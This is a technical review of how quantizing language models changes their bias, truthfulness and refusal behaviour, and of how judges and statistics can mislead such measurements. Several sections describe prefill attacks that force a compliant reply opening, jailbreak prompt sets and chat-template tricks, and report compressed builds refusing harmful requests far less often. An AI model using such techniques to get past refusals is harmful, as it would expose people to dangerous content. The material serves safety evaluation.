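Toxicity usually means the share of a model's replies that a classifier labels as insulting, hateful or threatening. Some tests instead measure how well the model recognises toxicity in other people's comments. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) uses one such test, Jigsaw, on several builds. A model that guessed would get a combined score of about 0.5, and the original Gemma-7B got 0.490. One of its builds got 0.548, but because the original did no better than guessing, the test is a poor guide to what the build has kept.

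The standard test of truthfulness is TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions. The score is the share of answers that a judge labels truthful. A lower score can mean that the compressed model repeats more popular falsehoods or that it knows less, so the score partly measures capability.

Bias has more tests than any other aspect of alignment. The best known is BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which has 58,492 multiple-choice questions on eleven kinds of social bias. An ambiguous question might describe a pensioner and a student in a phone shop and ask which of them couldn't work the phone. The text doesn't include the answer, so the right choice is "can't be determined". A disambiguated question adds the missing information to check whether the model uses it or follows the stereotype.

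Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, score the ambiguous questions by multiplying the share of answers that aren't "can't be determined" by a measure of how far those answers lean towards the stereotype. The formula simplifies to

bias score = (stereotyped answers − anti-stereotyped answers) / all answers

Suppose the original model answers "can't be determined" to 80 of 100 questions, gives the stereotyped answer to 12 and the anti-stereotyped answer to 8. Its bias score is 0.04. A compressed model that gives 40 "can't be determined" answers, 32 stereotyped and 28 anti-stereotyped also scores 0.04, although it makes unfounded guesses about people three times as often.

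Lower measured bias can also partly reflect more abstention. *QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) cites *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention* (Paxton, Wuraola and Thakker, 2026) for this point. A build that declines to choose between people even when the text gives the answer would be less biased on this measure but also less useful.

Other tests measure whether a model prefers one text to another. CrowS-Pairs compares the probabilities a model gives to a stereotyped sentence and a near-identical counterpart, and StereoSet does the same for continuations of a text. An unbiased model would prefer the stereotyped version half the time. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2025) describes WinoBias as a test of whether a model works out whom a pronoun refers to equally well when the answer fits a gender stereotype and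 when it doesn't.

A compressed model's score can move closer to 50 even when its behaviour has changed a lot. In Al Hakim and colleagues' results, the original Gemma-7B preferred the stereotyped English sentence in 60.9 per cent of CrowS-Pairs. A build made with SmoothQuant, a method that evens out extreme activations before rounding, preferred it in 43.6 per cent. They count this as an improvement of 4.5 points because 43.6 is closer to 50 than 60.9 is, even though the build reversed the original's preference.

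### Steady bias scores and changing answers

Hua and colleagues tested 50 quantized versions of ten models on 13 bias datasets. Total bias scores often held steady even though many individual answers changed. On one set of multi-turn conversations meant to elicit bias, 21 per cent of replies switched between biased and unbiased in cases where the total hadn't changed significantly. On BBQ and a word-association test, the figure was 13 to 14 per cent. As with wrong answers on capability tests, the flips came mostly where the original model's uncertainty was high. Between 10 and 20 per cent of high-uncertainty answers flipped, compared with mostly less than 2 per cent of low-uncertainty ones.

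Such flips can harm one group and benefit another. Across the builds of Qwen2.5-14B, biased BBQ answers became 10.3 points less common for short people and 7 points more common for men. The largest changes Hua and colleagues report, −14.1 and +18.6 points, come from two different models, so they don't show that groups diverged that far within a single build.

Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, asked three models 12,148 ambiguous BBQ questions at 16, 8, 6, 4 and 3 bits. They collected five answers to each question from each model at each precision, for a total of 911,100 records. From 16 bits to 3 bits, the average share of stereotyped answers rose from 17.5 to 24.2 per cent, while the share of "unknown" answers fell from 76.4 to 63.1 per cent.

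Rath and Maliakkal's averages clearly show that compressed models answered "unknown" less often when the text didn't settle the question. They don't establish the paper's stronger conclusion, that the models fall back on stereotypes from pretraining. Each question has three options, so the remaining answers, the anti-stereotyped ones, must have risen from 6.1 to 12.7 per cent. Stereotyped answers rose by almost the same number of points, and the bias score above would go from 0.114 to 0.115.

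They also tracked the questions on which the original model never gave a stereotyped answer in five draws, and counted a question as newly biased if the compressed build gave at least one. At 8 bits, fewer than 1 per cent of these questions were newly biased in every model. The share rose from 2.2 per cent at 4 bits to 6.0 per cent at 3 bits for Qwen2.5-7B, from 3.4 to 21.1 per cent for Phi-3.5-mini, and from 5.6 to 17.7 per cent for Mistral-7B.

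Like the conditional flip rate, this measure counts changes in only one direction. On questions where the original model had consistently given stereotyped answers, the share of those answers fell from 95.8 to 70.6 per cent at 3 bits. Some of the newly biased questions may also be due to chance, though the low figures at 8 bits suggest that this effect is small. Rath and Maliakkal also don't report how many answers they failed to parse at each precision. If the 3-bit builds produced many more of these, the remaining answers may not be a fair sample.

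### Who labels the replies?

Keyword matching, the scoring method that needs the least computation, looks for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I can't help". It misses refusals worded differently, and it counts a reply as a refusal if it opens with an apology and then gives the harmful answer. In Kadadekar's study, keyword matching and a model judge gave refusal rates 65 percentage points apart for one Mistral-7B build. The builds that lost the most refusals also tended to open their replies in more varied ways, so a list of phrases written for the original model may work less well on them. Keyword matching is useless when a tester forces the start of the reply, because the forced words fill the part that the program checks.

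A safety classifier is a model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Its label doesn't show whether the reply did what the user asked, especially when the request was mild. Hua and colleagues used Meta's Llama Guard 3 for their open-ended tests and had a graduate student label 400 replies as a check. The student agreed with the classifier in 64 per cent of cases where it detected a change between the original and compressed models, and in 88 per cent of cases where it detected none.

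Hua and colleagues conclude from this that some of their flip rates are upper bounds, but that overlooks the changes the classifier missed. If it finds changes in 21 of 100 pairs, these rates imply about 13 real changes among them and another 9 among the remaining 79, or roughly 23 in all. The errors nearly cancel in the total, but the label on any particular pair is still unreliable. Another classifier, Qwen3Guard, did better on single replies, where 93 per cent of those it flagged were unsafe by the student's labels. For changes between two replies, the figure fell to 78 per cent, because a mistake about either reply can create a false change.

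A model judge is a general chat model given written instructions for labelling responses. Kadadekar had a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabel 11,470 items that the first judge, Gemma 3 12B, had scored. The two judges agreed on 89.9 per cent of items overall, with agreement of 98.0 per cent on BBQ, 91.1 on refusal, 86.1 on jailbreaks and 73.8 on TruthfulQA. Because they disagreed on more than a quarter of the TruthfulQA items, a shift of a few points in truthfulness is weak evidence of a real change.

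Kadadekar also reports Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two judges would agree if each kept the same overall mix of labels but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Kadadekar reports a kappa of 0.873 with 89.9 per cent agreement, which implies a chance agreement of only about 20 per cent. But each task has just two labels, and judges who use them at similar rates agree by chance about half the time or more, which would limit kappa to about 0.80. Kadadekar probably pooled the labels from all the tasks, which lowers chance agreement because no judge would label a reply to a harmful request "truthful".

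Two model judges can also make the same mistakes, so Kaya, the study's only author, judged replies personally and compared the results with a model judge's. The two agreed on 78, 81 and 90 per cent of replies from the three models, with kappas of 0.50, 0.60 and 0.52. The 90 per cent figure, for Qwen3-4B, overstates how well they agreed, because most of that model's replies were harmless and chance alone would have produced about 79 per cent agreement.

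In most of the disagreements, the human label was harmful and the judge's was not. The judge labelled 21.1 per cent of the replies from Qwen2.5-3B and its 4-bit build as harmful, compared with 38.3 per cent under the human labels. Much of this gap came from truncated replies. Kaya stopped every reply at 128 tokens, and 85 per cent of the 4-bit build's replies reached that limit. Many began with something like a refusal, then started to comply before they were cut off. The judge tended to look for harmful content in the text, while Kaya counted a reply as harmful if it had clearly begun to provide such content. They disagreed on 27.9 per cent of truncated replies and 12.9 per cent of the rest.

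The choice of scorer also affects the measured difference between the original model and the compressed build. The table shows the percentage-point change in harmful replies when Kaya forced the start of each reply.

| Scorer | Qwen3-4B, 4-bit | Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit | Qwen2.5-3B, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | −4.0 | +0.7 | +19.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | −1.4 | +1.8 | +11.0 |
| Model judge | −1.6 | 0.0 | +6.2 |

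All three agree that Qwen2.5-3B changed most, but they disagree about the size. If a judge catches a share s of the harmful replies and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless ones, and both are the same for original and build, then

measured shift = (s − f) × true shift

Kaya's figures imply that the judge flagged about half of the harmful replies from Qwen2.5-3B and about 4 per cent of the others. Any change measured by the judge would therefore be a little under half the size of the real change. The human estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent interval from 6.0 to 33.4 points, because Kaya labelled only a sample.

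A judge can be reliable for one label and poor for another. Ferrara had a person label 80 continuations of articles that open with a stereotype. Claude Sonnet 5 closely matched the person on the share that endorsed the stereotype (14.1 per cent against 14.8), but it labelled far more as rebuttals (76 per cent against 47). Comparing a compressed model with its original under the same judge removes some of this error, unless compression produces a kind of reply that the judge handles differently.

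### Choosing an answer and writing one

A multiple-choice test measures whether a model can pick the acceptable answer from a set of options. This is closer to testing what the model knows about safety than how it behaves, because in ordinary use the model has to write the answer itself.

Ferrara ran an open-ended test and several short tests on builds of Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B, and on Bonsai-27B, a 1-bit model that another developer trained from the Qwen model. The open-ended test gives the model the beginning of an article that states a stereotype and asks for a continuation. A reply counts as a rebuttal if it challenges, corrects or declines the stereotype. The short tests are direct harmful requests, XSTest and ambiguous BBQ questions. The table gives changes from the original model in percentage points, as judged by Claude. For the short tests, it lists only drops of at least 3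 points.

| Model | Bits per weight | Rebuttals | Endorsements | Drops on the short tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 5.24 | +1.4 | +1.2 | none |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2.79 | −24.8 | −0.1 | none |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2.27 | −53.7 | +0.3 | BBQ −20.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2.22 | −27.6 | +16.9 | harmful requests −5.7, unsafe XSTest requests −3.1 |
| Bonsai-27B | 1.13 | −28.4 | +20.4 | BBQ −7.7 |

The 2.22-bit Gemma build got every BBQ question right while endorsing far more stereotypes in its own writing. A second judge, Google's Gemini, measured a rise in endorsements of only 5.0 points, so the size of the rise is uncertain. For Bonsai, Gemini confirmed most of the rise, measuring 17.4 points. Bonsai still refused 98.8 per cent of directly harmful requests, but the share of articles it explicitly declined to continue fell from 26.1 to 2.9 per cent. Refusing plainly dangerous requests and declining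 to elaborate on a prejudice are evidently separate behaviours, so a test of one can miss the loss of the other.

The short tests are still somewhat useful as a warning. Together, they flagged the three builds that lost many rebuttals even among answers that did continue the article, but they didn't show what had gone wrong or how badly.

Results on the same multiple-choice questions depend on how the tester obtains the answer. Rath and Maliakkal had models, including Qwen2.5-7B, write the letter of their answer, and at 16 bits the models chose "unknown" about three-quarters of the time. Hua and colleagues, who also tested Qwen2.5-7B, calculated the probability of each option's wording and took the highest. Under that method "unknown" typically had a probability near zero, so their BBQ flips are mostly changes from one unfounded guess to another, whereas Rath and Maliakkal mainly measured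 how often a model stopped abstaining.

### Broken replies and broken chat formats

The 2.79-bit Qwen build lost its rebuttals mainly because it often repeated the opening of the article and wrote nothing else. It did this in 26 per cent of its answers, and the 2.27-bit build did so in 53 per cent. Before Ferrara added a rule for such cases, Claude had labelled 55 of the first build's repetitions and 68 of the second's as endorsements, even though the repeated sentences came from the test. Gemini had labelled none of them as endorsements.

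Leaving the repetitions out also changes the result. The 2.27-bit build endorsed stereotypes about as often as the original across all its answers, but 10.7 points more often among the answers that continued the article. A tester needs to report both figures and the share of broken replies, because either figure alone is misleading.

The chat format can also break. Chat models use special tokens to mark where each turn begins and ends, and post-training teaches refusal within that format. A build that handles these tokens badly may continue the user's text instead of answering it, or fail to stop after its own reply. A judge may then report lost alignment even though the model would still refuse if it recognised the text as a request.

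Kaya found such a fault in a build of Qwen2.5-3B in MXFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format. The build didn't end its turn in 10.5 per cent of its replies to 200 harmless prompts, and went on to write the user's next message. None of the other builds tested did this. When Kaya converted the rounded weights back to 16-bit storage, the fault still appeared in 8.5 per cent of replies, so it came from the rounding rather than the software that runs 4-bit weights. The same build continued harmful replies about as often as the original, with a shift of −0.7 points.

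In *Quantization Breaks the Format*, Park, Kim and Lee (2026) examine how compression affects the safety of chat formats on small devices. They attack GGUF builds by writing the start of a compliant reply into the assistant's turn. Because the model didn't choose those words, the attack tests how the build recovers from a bad start as well as whether it would refuse on its own. According to Kaya, the failures at 2 bits are concentrated in the smallest models.

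The tester's own formatting can cause similar problems. Hua and colleagues note that departing from a model's chat template can act as a jailbreak, and they used each model's template on all but two of their datasets. Running the original and the build with the same template rules out one source of false differences. Harmless prompts help find others. If a build also repeats the question or writes the user's next turn when someone asks for a recipe, the fault isn't specific to refusal.

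## How can a real change in refusal be told from noise?

Almost any change to a model's weights alters which prompts it refuses, even if its overall refusal rate stays the same. Kaya designed a study, dated November 2026, to separate real changes in refusal from this noise. It compares compressed builds of Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B with their 16-bit originals on the same prompts. Kaya wrote down the main tests before collecting the data for them, which makes it harder to present a chance result as a finding. Kaya kept the plan in a private repository rather than a public registry, so readers have to ask for the repository's history to check the dates.

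In the forced-start setting, each model received 562 harmful requests, and Kaya filled in the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to see how readily the model would continue it. In the free-start setting, each model received 400 jailbreak prompts and wrote its whole reply itself. A judge model decided whether each reply did what the prompt asked. Decoding was greedy, so the models always chose their most likely next token.

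With greedy decoding and unchanged weights, a model should give the same reply every time. Kaya regenerated 100 replies from Qwen2.5-3B and 100 from Llama-3.2-3B, and every one matched token for token, so flips between builds in this set-up come from the weights. Kaya then used an 8-bit build of each model as a null, a comparison that should show no real change. The table shows the forced-start results, where a positive net shift means more harmful replies.

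| | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost likelihood at 8 bits (nats per token) | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.002 |
| 8-bit replies identical to the original's | 8% | 35% | 7% |
| Labels flipped at 8 bits | 9.6% | 10.1% | 3.0% |
| Net shift at 8 bits (points) | +0.7 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Labels flipped at 4 bits | 18.0% | 18.5% | 8.0% |
| Net shift at 4 bits (points) | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |

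None of the 8-bit shifts differed significantly from zero, because the flips mostly cancelled out. For Llama-3.2-3B, the figures imply that about 57 replies flipped: roughly 25 became harmful and 32 stopped being harmful. Listing only the 25 could make the 8-bit build look as if it had lost part of its safety training. Kaya's explanation is that many forced-start replies are close to the boundary between refusing and complying, so a tiny change in the weights alters an early token and the rest of the reply follows from it.

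An 8-bit build can't always be treated as a no-change baseline, though. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tested eight models with fewer than 2 billion weights on 520 harmful requests. With 8-bit LLM.int8(), SmolLM2-1.7B refused about 10 percentage points more often than at 16 bits, while the other seven models showed no significant change. In 4-bit NF4, the same model refused 18.5 points less often. LLM.int8() rounds activations as well as weights, whereas Kaya's 8-bit builds round only weights, which may be why Kaya saw no such shift.

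Rounding activations also makes a reply depend on which other prompts are in the same batch. When Abbas and colleagues shuffled the order of the prompts, 35 of SmolLM2-1.7B's labels changed at 8 bits, compared with 1 at 16 bits. Despite these changes, refusals rose by nearly the same amount in both orders (9.2 and 10.0 points).

### Flips without any compression

Chat programs often choose tokens at random, in proportion to their probabilities, instead of always taking the most likely one. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is, and a number called the seed fixes the random draws. When Kaya sampled replies this way in the forced start, two runs of the same original disagreed on 15.1 per cent of prompts for Qwen2.5-3B and 18.9 per cent for Llama-3.2-3B. The original and its 4-bit build disagreed on 18.1 per cent for Qwen and 19.4 per cent for Llama. For Llama, switching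 to the 4-bit build therefore produced hardly more flips than running the original again.

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured the same instability on a larger scale. Four models with 7 to 12 billion weights each answered 876 harmful requests at four temperatures, with five seeds at each temperature. A judge labelled every reply as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 per cent of requests received more than one label across the 20 runs. Across only the five runs at temperature 0 (greedy decoding), the share was 4.9 to 12.0 per cent, and across the five at temperature 1 it was 12.6 to 23.6 per cent.

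Larsen's rates aren't directly comparable with Kaya's. Larsen counts a request as flipped if any of its replies gets a different label, so the rate rises with the number of runs, while Kaya compares two runs at a time. Larsen also uses three labels, and counting partial compliance as refusal cut the average rate across the four models from 24.9 to 11.4 per cent. By Larsen's threshold, 89 per cent of the 112 requests related to copyright were unstable, but none of the 15 about self-harm were.

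The flips at temperature 0 are surprising, since greedy decoding should give the same reply each time. Qwen2.5-7B gave identical text across all five seeds for only 17.6 per cent of requests. Larsen thinks the likely cause is that graphics chips add numbers in different orders when they process many requests together, which slightly changes the rounding. The judge also caused some flips, giving mixed labels to nine of the 154 requests for which Qwen2.5-7B's five replies were identical. Kaya's exact repeats show that a tester can avoid this kind of noise, but a test on an ordinary server may include it.

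Answers on capability tests can also change when the model hasn't. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, ran Llama-3.1-8B twice with the same command, and 1.3 per cent of its scored answers flipped. Changing the serving software, the number of chips or the type of chip flipped 2.4 to 2.8 per cent. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* reports less noise for models that choose from a fixed list of answers. Restarts and changes of software, batch size or low-level code flipped at most 0.92 per cent of 2,400 decisions, while compressing the models to 4 bits flipped 3.5 to 5.8 per cent.

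### Do the flips lean one way?

A flip rate above zero is normal, and no particular rate marks the point where damage begins. The direction of the flips is easier to test. If compression has no overall effect, flips towards compliance should be as likely as flips towards refusal.

In Kaya's free-start result for Llama-3.2-3B, for example, the original model complied with 180 of the 400 prompts and the default 4-bit build complied with 139.

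| | Build complies | Build doesn't comply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original complies | 126 | 54 | 180 |
| Original doesn't comply | 13 | 207 | 220 |
| Total | 139 | 261 | 400 |

The flip rate is (54 + 13) / 400, or 16.8 per cent. The net shift is (13 − 54) / 400, or −10.3 percentage points.

McNemar's test uses only the 67 prompts that flipped. If both directions were equally likely, the flips would behave like 67 tosses of a fair coin. The expected number in each direction would be 33.5, with a standard deviation of about 4, so the 54 flips in one direction are about five standard deviations above the expected number. Kaya calculated the exact probability of a split at least this uneven as about 4.5 in ten million.

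Pairing the prompts also makes the estimate more precise. The 95 per cent interval around the 10.3-point drop is 6.2 to 14.0 points, or about 4 points either way. If Kaya had given the original and the build separate sets of 400 prompts, the margin would have been nearly 7 points, because some of the difference could have come from one set being harder to refuse.

Kübler and colleagues tested two builds of Llama-3.1-8B that show why the direction of the flips matters more than their number. One build uses 8-bit floating-point numbers for the weights and activations, and the other uses them for the KV cache and attention. The first flipped 8.7 per cent of about 25,000 benchmark answers and scored 0.04 points higher than the original. The second flipped 9.0 per cent and scored 0.79 points lower, a drop that would occur by chance less than once in 50,000 tests. A rule that rejected builds with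 more than 5 per cent flips would have rejected both. They use a one-sided version of the test because they care only about losses of accuracy. For refusal, a two-sided test makes more sense, since a build can drift towards compliance or towards refusing too much.

Testing many builds also creates false alarms. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, about one comparison in twenty will look significant even if nothing has changed. Kaya uses Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value in a group of tests by the number of tests, the next smallest by one less, and so on. An 8-bit llama.cpp build of Llama-3.2-3B complied with jailbreak prompts 2.8 percentage points less often than the original (p = 0.027). This was one of four such comparisons, so the corrected p-value is 0.11, which is not significant.

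Effects that get noticed because they are large tend to shrink when measured again, so it also helps to retest them on fresh prompts. Kaya first tried the free start on a development set of 200 jailbreak prompts, where 4-bit Qwen3-4B complied 10.0 points more often than its original and 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B complied 14.5 points less often. On 400 held-out prompts, which Kaya hadn't used in planning the test, the shifts were +3.8 and −10.3 points, and only Llama's was significant after correction.

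A statistical test cannot correct for a judge whose mistakes change with compression. Across the eight models that Abbas and colleagues tested, a keyword detector recorded a 4.7-point drop in refusals at 4 bits. Correcting the estimate with human labels reduced the drop to 3.6 points. The other 1.1 points came from replies that people would still have called refusals but the detector no longer counted.

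### How many prompts does a test need?

The standard error used earlier for accuracy scores also applies to refusal. Kübler and colleagues show that it is √(flip rate / number of prompts) for a build with no real net shift. The half-width of a 95 per cent interval is 1.96 times the standard error. The table uses flip rates of 10 per cent, about what Kaya found for two of the 8-bit builds, and 18 per cent, about what Kaya found for the 4-bit builds of the same two models.

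| Prompts | Half-width at 10% flips | Half-width at 18% flips |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.2 points | 8.3 points |
| 400 | 3.1 points | 4.2 points |
| 562 | 2.6 points | 3.5 points |
| 1,730 | 1.5 points | 2.0 points |

A test with 100 prompts could easily miss a 5-point change in refusal. Kaya ran into this problem while checking a reconstructed copy of the 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B build. On the first 150 prompts, refusal shifted by +0.7 points in the copy and +4.7 in the real build, but the sample was too small to tell whether the two differed. On all 562 prompts, the shifts were +4.8 and +6.2.

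Reliably detecting a 5-point change takes more prompts than getting a half-width of 5 points. At a flip rate of 18 per cent, about 280 prompts give that half-width, but a true 5-point shift would be significant only about half the time. Detecting it 80 per cent of the time takes about 560 prompts. The chance of detecting a real effect is called power, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) includes it in a sample-size formula for comparing two models on the same questions. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, studied changes in behaviour after fine-tuning and found that most of the noise came from the models' own variability. More prompts may therefore help more than a better judge.

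A small test can miss a real change, so failing to find a change doesn't show that there is none. An equivalence test starts from a margin, the largest change the tester is willing to ignore. The build passes if the whole 90 per cent interval around its change lies inside the margin. This amounts to two tests at the 5 per cent level, one ruling out an increase larger than the margin and the other a decrease larger than the margin. Kaya's margin is 5 points in either direction. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) used the same procedure for the general quality of replies, with a margin of 0.3 points on a seven-point scale.

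In the forced start, 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B passed the equivalence test under the judge's labels, with intervals of −3.0 to +3.0 points and −3.6 to +0.4 points respectively. With Kaya's own labels, which cover only a sample of the replies, the intervals were −9.1 to +10.7 and −10.8 to +0.3, too wide to show equivalence. By the formula above, all three 8-bit builds would pass under the judge's labels. With 100 prompts and 18 per cent flips, no build could pass, because the interval would extend 7 points either side of the measured shift.

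A 5-point margin is wide for a model that almost never complies with harmful requests. With no forced tokens, Qwen2.5-3B's compliance rate rose from 1.6 to 4.3 per cent at 4 bits. Of the 19 prompts whose outcome changed, 17 went from refusal to compliance, so the increase is statistically significant. But its 95 per cent interval, 1.2 to 4.3 points, lies entirely inside the margin, so the 4-bit version would count as equivalent to the original while complying with well over twice as many harmful requests. The margin for a model like this should be much smaller, which means using many more prompts.

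### Two shifts in opposite directions

Kaya found two significant shifts in the main tests of the default 4-bit builds. Qwen2.5-3B became more likely to continue a compliant reply that Kaya had started. Its replies to 68 prompts flipped towards harmful content, and its replies to 33 flipped away from it. Llama-3.2-3B became less likely to comply with jailbreak prompts. Qwen3-4B showed no significant shift in either setting.

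| Net shift at 4 bits (points) | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced start | **+6.2** | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Free start | −2.3 | **−10.3** | +3.8 |

Averaging over the models would have hidden the first shift. Across the forced-start results of all three, 138 prompts flipped towards harmful content and 112 away from it, a split that could easily arise by chance.

Both shifts also depend on how the reply begins. The Qwen2.5-3B shift was about as large with two forced tokens as with eight, at 6.8 points, but it fell to 4.3 points and was no longer significant after correction when Kaya used a generic agreeable opening instead. The Llama-3.2-3B shift disappeared when Kaya forced that same opening on the jailbreak prompts, so on those prompts it depends on the model generating its own first words. It also appeared on another set of harmful requests with no forced opening,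 where the 4-bit Llama build complied 5.0 points less often than the original.

### Matching the size of the rounding error

Any disturbance as large as the rounding errors might make Qwen2.5-3B more compliant and Llama-3.2-3B less so. To test this, Kaya made copies of both models with artificial errors as large as those from rounding.

The next table shows what each of Kaya's alterations could do to the four weights from the rounding example near the start: 0.31, −0.12, 0.04 and −0.80.

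| Copy | Errors | Resulting weights |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit build | −0.01, +0.02, −0.04, 0 | 0.30, −0.10, 0, −0.80 |
| Mirror image | +0.01, −0.02, +0.04, 0 | 0.32, −0.14, 0.08, −0.80 |
| Shuffled | +0.02, 0, −0.01, −0.04 | 0.33, −0.12, 0.03, −0.84 |
| Gaussian | −0.02, +0.03, +0.02, +0.02 | 0.29, −0.09, 0.06, −0.78 |
| Half size | −0.005, +0.01, −0.02, 0 | 0.305, −0.11, 0.02, −0.80 |
| Double size | −0.02, +0.04, −0.08, 0 | 0.29, −0.08, −0.04, −0.80 |

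The mirror image reverses the sign of every error. Shuffling keeps the same errors but moves them to different weights within the same group. The Gaussian copy replaces them with random numbers from a bell curve. In each of the first four rows, the squared errors add up to 0.0021, so the disturbances are equally large by that measure. Kaya matched the size in the same way for every row of every matrix that the 4-bit build rounds, then gave the copies the same prompts as the real builds. The shifts below are in percentage points.

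| Copy | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit build | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Mirror image | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled, three copies | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian, three copies | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Half size | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Double size | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The six random copies averaged +0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 for Llama-3.2-3B, and neither average differed significantly from zero. So neither model generally moves in the direction of its 4-bit build when its weights are disturbed. Kaya concludes that each shift depends on the specific rounding error.

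The mirror images support this. Neither shifted significantly on its own, but each moved in the opposite direction from the real build, and the difference between build and mirror image was significant for both models. The opposite movement also helps rule out a fluke in the original's replies. If the original Llama had by chance complied unusually often with these 400 prompts, every altered copy, including the mirror image, should have appeared less compliant.

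The half-size and double-size errors fit the same pattern, with the shift growing almost in proportion to the error. At half size, Llama-3.2-3B's likelihood loss was only 0.005 nats per token, but the copy was 5.8 points less compliant (95 per cent interval 2.2 to 9.2). A perplexity check would probably have passed it. No standard compression method produces this copy, so the result shows what such a check can miss, but not how often it misses such changes in real builds.

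These experiments don't show that rounding is worse for refusal than random damage of the same size. Random copies of Llama-3.2-3B also shifted, one by −7.3 points and another by +6.5, and both shifts were significant before correction for multiple tests. The six copies have a standard deviation of about 5 points, and the real build is less than two standard deviations from their average. The real rounding error could simply be another disturbance, with a somewhat larger effect than most. For Qwen2.5-3B, the real build is further from the random copies. Six copies per model are too few to settle whether rounding is worse, and Kaya notes that the three shuffled Llama copies alone averaged about half the real shift.

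Builds with the same number of bits differ, as they should if each rounding error has its own effect. AWQ reproduced Qwen2.5-3B's shift, at +4.8 points, but not Llama-3.2-3B's, at +1.0. The llama.cpp format Q4_K_M moved neither model significantly, although it flipped 15.8 per cent of Qwen2.5-3B's labels and 11.5 per cent of Llama-3.2-3B's. Qwen2.5-3B's Q4_K_M build uses 5.00 bits per weight, the same as another of Kaya's builds, which shifted by +4.1 points. Two studies of different 4-bit builds of the same model can therefore reach opposite conclusions without either having made a mistake.

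These results come from three models with 3 to 4 billion weights, and larger models may respond differently. Kaya measured the shifts using greedy decoding and replies capped at 128 tokens, whereas people mostly use chat models with sampling and longer replies. Both shifts remained when Kaya tripled the cap on 150 prompts per setting. Kaya was the only human annotator and labelled only forced-start replies, so the evidence for Llama-3.2-3B's free-start shift comes from automated judges. Llama Guard 3's labels also showed a drop there, but a smaller one of 7.2 points.

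## Do good capability scores show that alignment has survived?

Testing every build for refusal takes time, so a developer might check capability first and run safety tests only if the scores drop. Kadadekar tested this shortcut on six models: Llama-3.2-1B and 3B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7B, Mistral-7B, and phi-2 (2.7 billion weights). The study has 51 rows, each for one model in one format. Forty are GGUF files, with up to seven levels of precision per model, from 16 bits down to 2. The other eleven are 4-bit builds, five from AWQ and six from GPTQ. Six of the GGUF files are baselines (16-bit for the four smaller models, 8-bit for the two largest), which leaves 45 builds to compare with them.

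The quality part has 735 prompts per row, including summaries, questions, code and creative writing. Kadadekar scored the replies for coherence and with BERTScore and ROUGE-L, which measure how closely a reply resembles a reference answer. The safety part has 468 prompts, made up of harmful requests from the standard AdvBench set, jailbreaks, and questions from TruthfulQA and BBQ.

Kadadekar calls a build a "hidden danger" if its quality drops by no more than 2 points while its refusal rate drops by at least 10. If quality drops by between 2 and 5 points, the build is a near case. The study found one near case and nine hidden dangers, seven of them among the eleven AWQ and GPTQ builds. The table gives changes from the baseline in points. The keyword and judge columns are two ways of scoring refusal on the same replies.

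| Build | BERTScore | Refusal, by keyword | Refusal, by judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 | −44.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 | −37.4 |
| phi-2, GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 | −28.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 | −21.8 |
| Mistral-7B, AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 | not listed |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 3-bit GGUF | +1.0 | −13.6 | −3.6 |
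| Mistral-7B, GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 | not listed |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 2-bit GGUF | +2.4 | −12.3 | −3.6 |
| Mistral-7B, 2-bit GGUF (near case) | −2.1 | −11.4 | −8.4 |

The published changes are multiples of 1/220, so each refusal rate apparently covers 220 prompts. If a fifth of the labels flipped, the 95 per cent interval would extend about 6 points either way, so noise can't explain drops of 20 points or more. A developer who looked only at BERTScore would have approved the GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-3B, which scored the same as its original but refused about 21 points less often.

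### Keywords against a judge

Kadadekar's paper names Gemma 3 12B as the primary judge, but the drops of 12 to 68 points it reports come from keyword matching. The judge's figures are in Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 142 v3* (2026), a longer account on Kadadekar's research site. By the judge's labels, refusal in the two GGUF hidden dangers dropped by 3.6 points, so neither would meet the 10-point rule.

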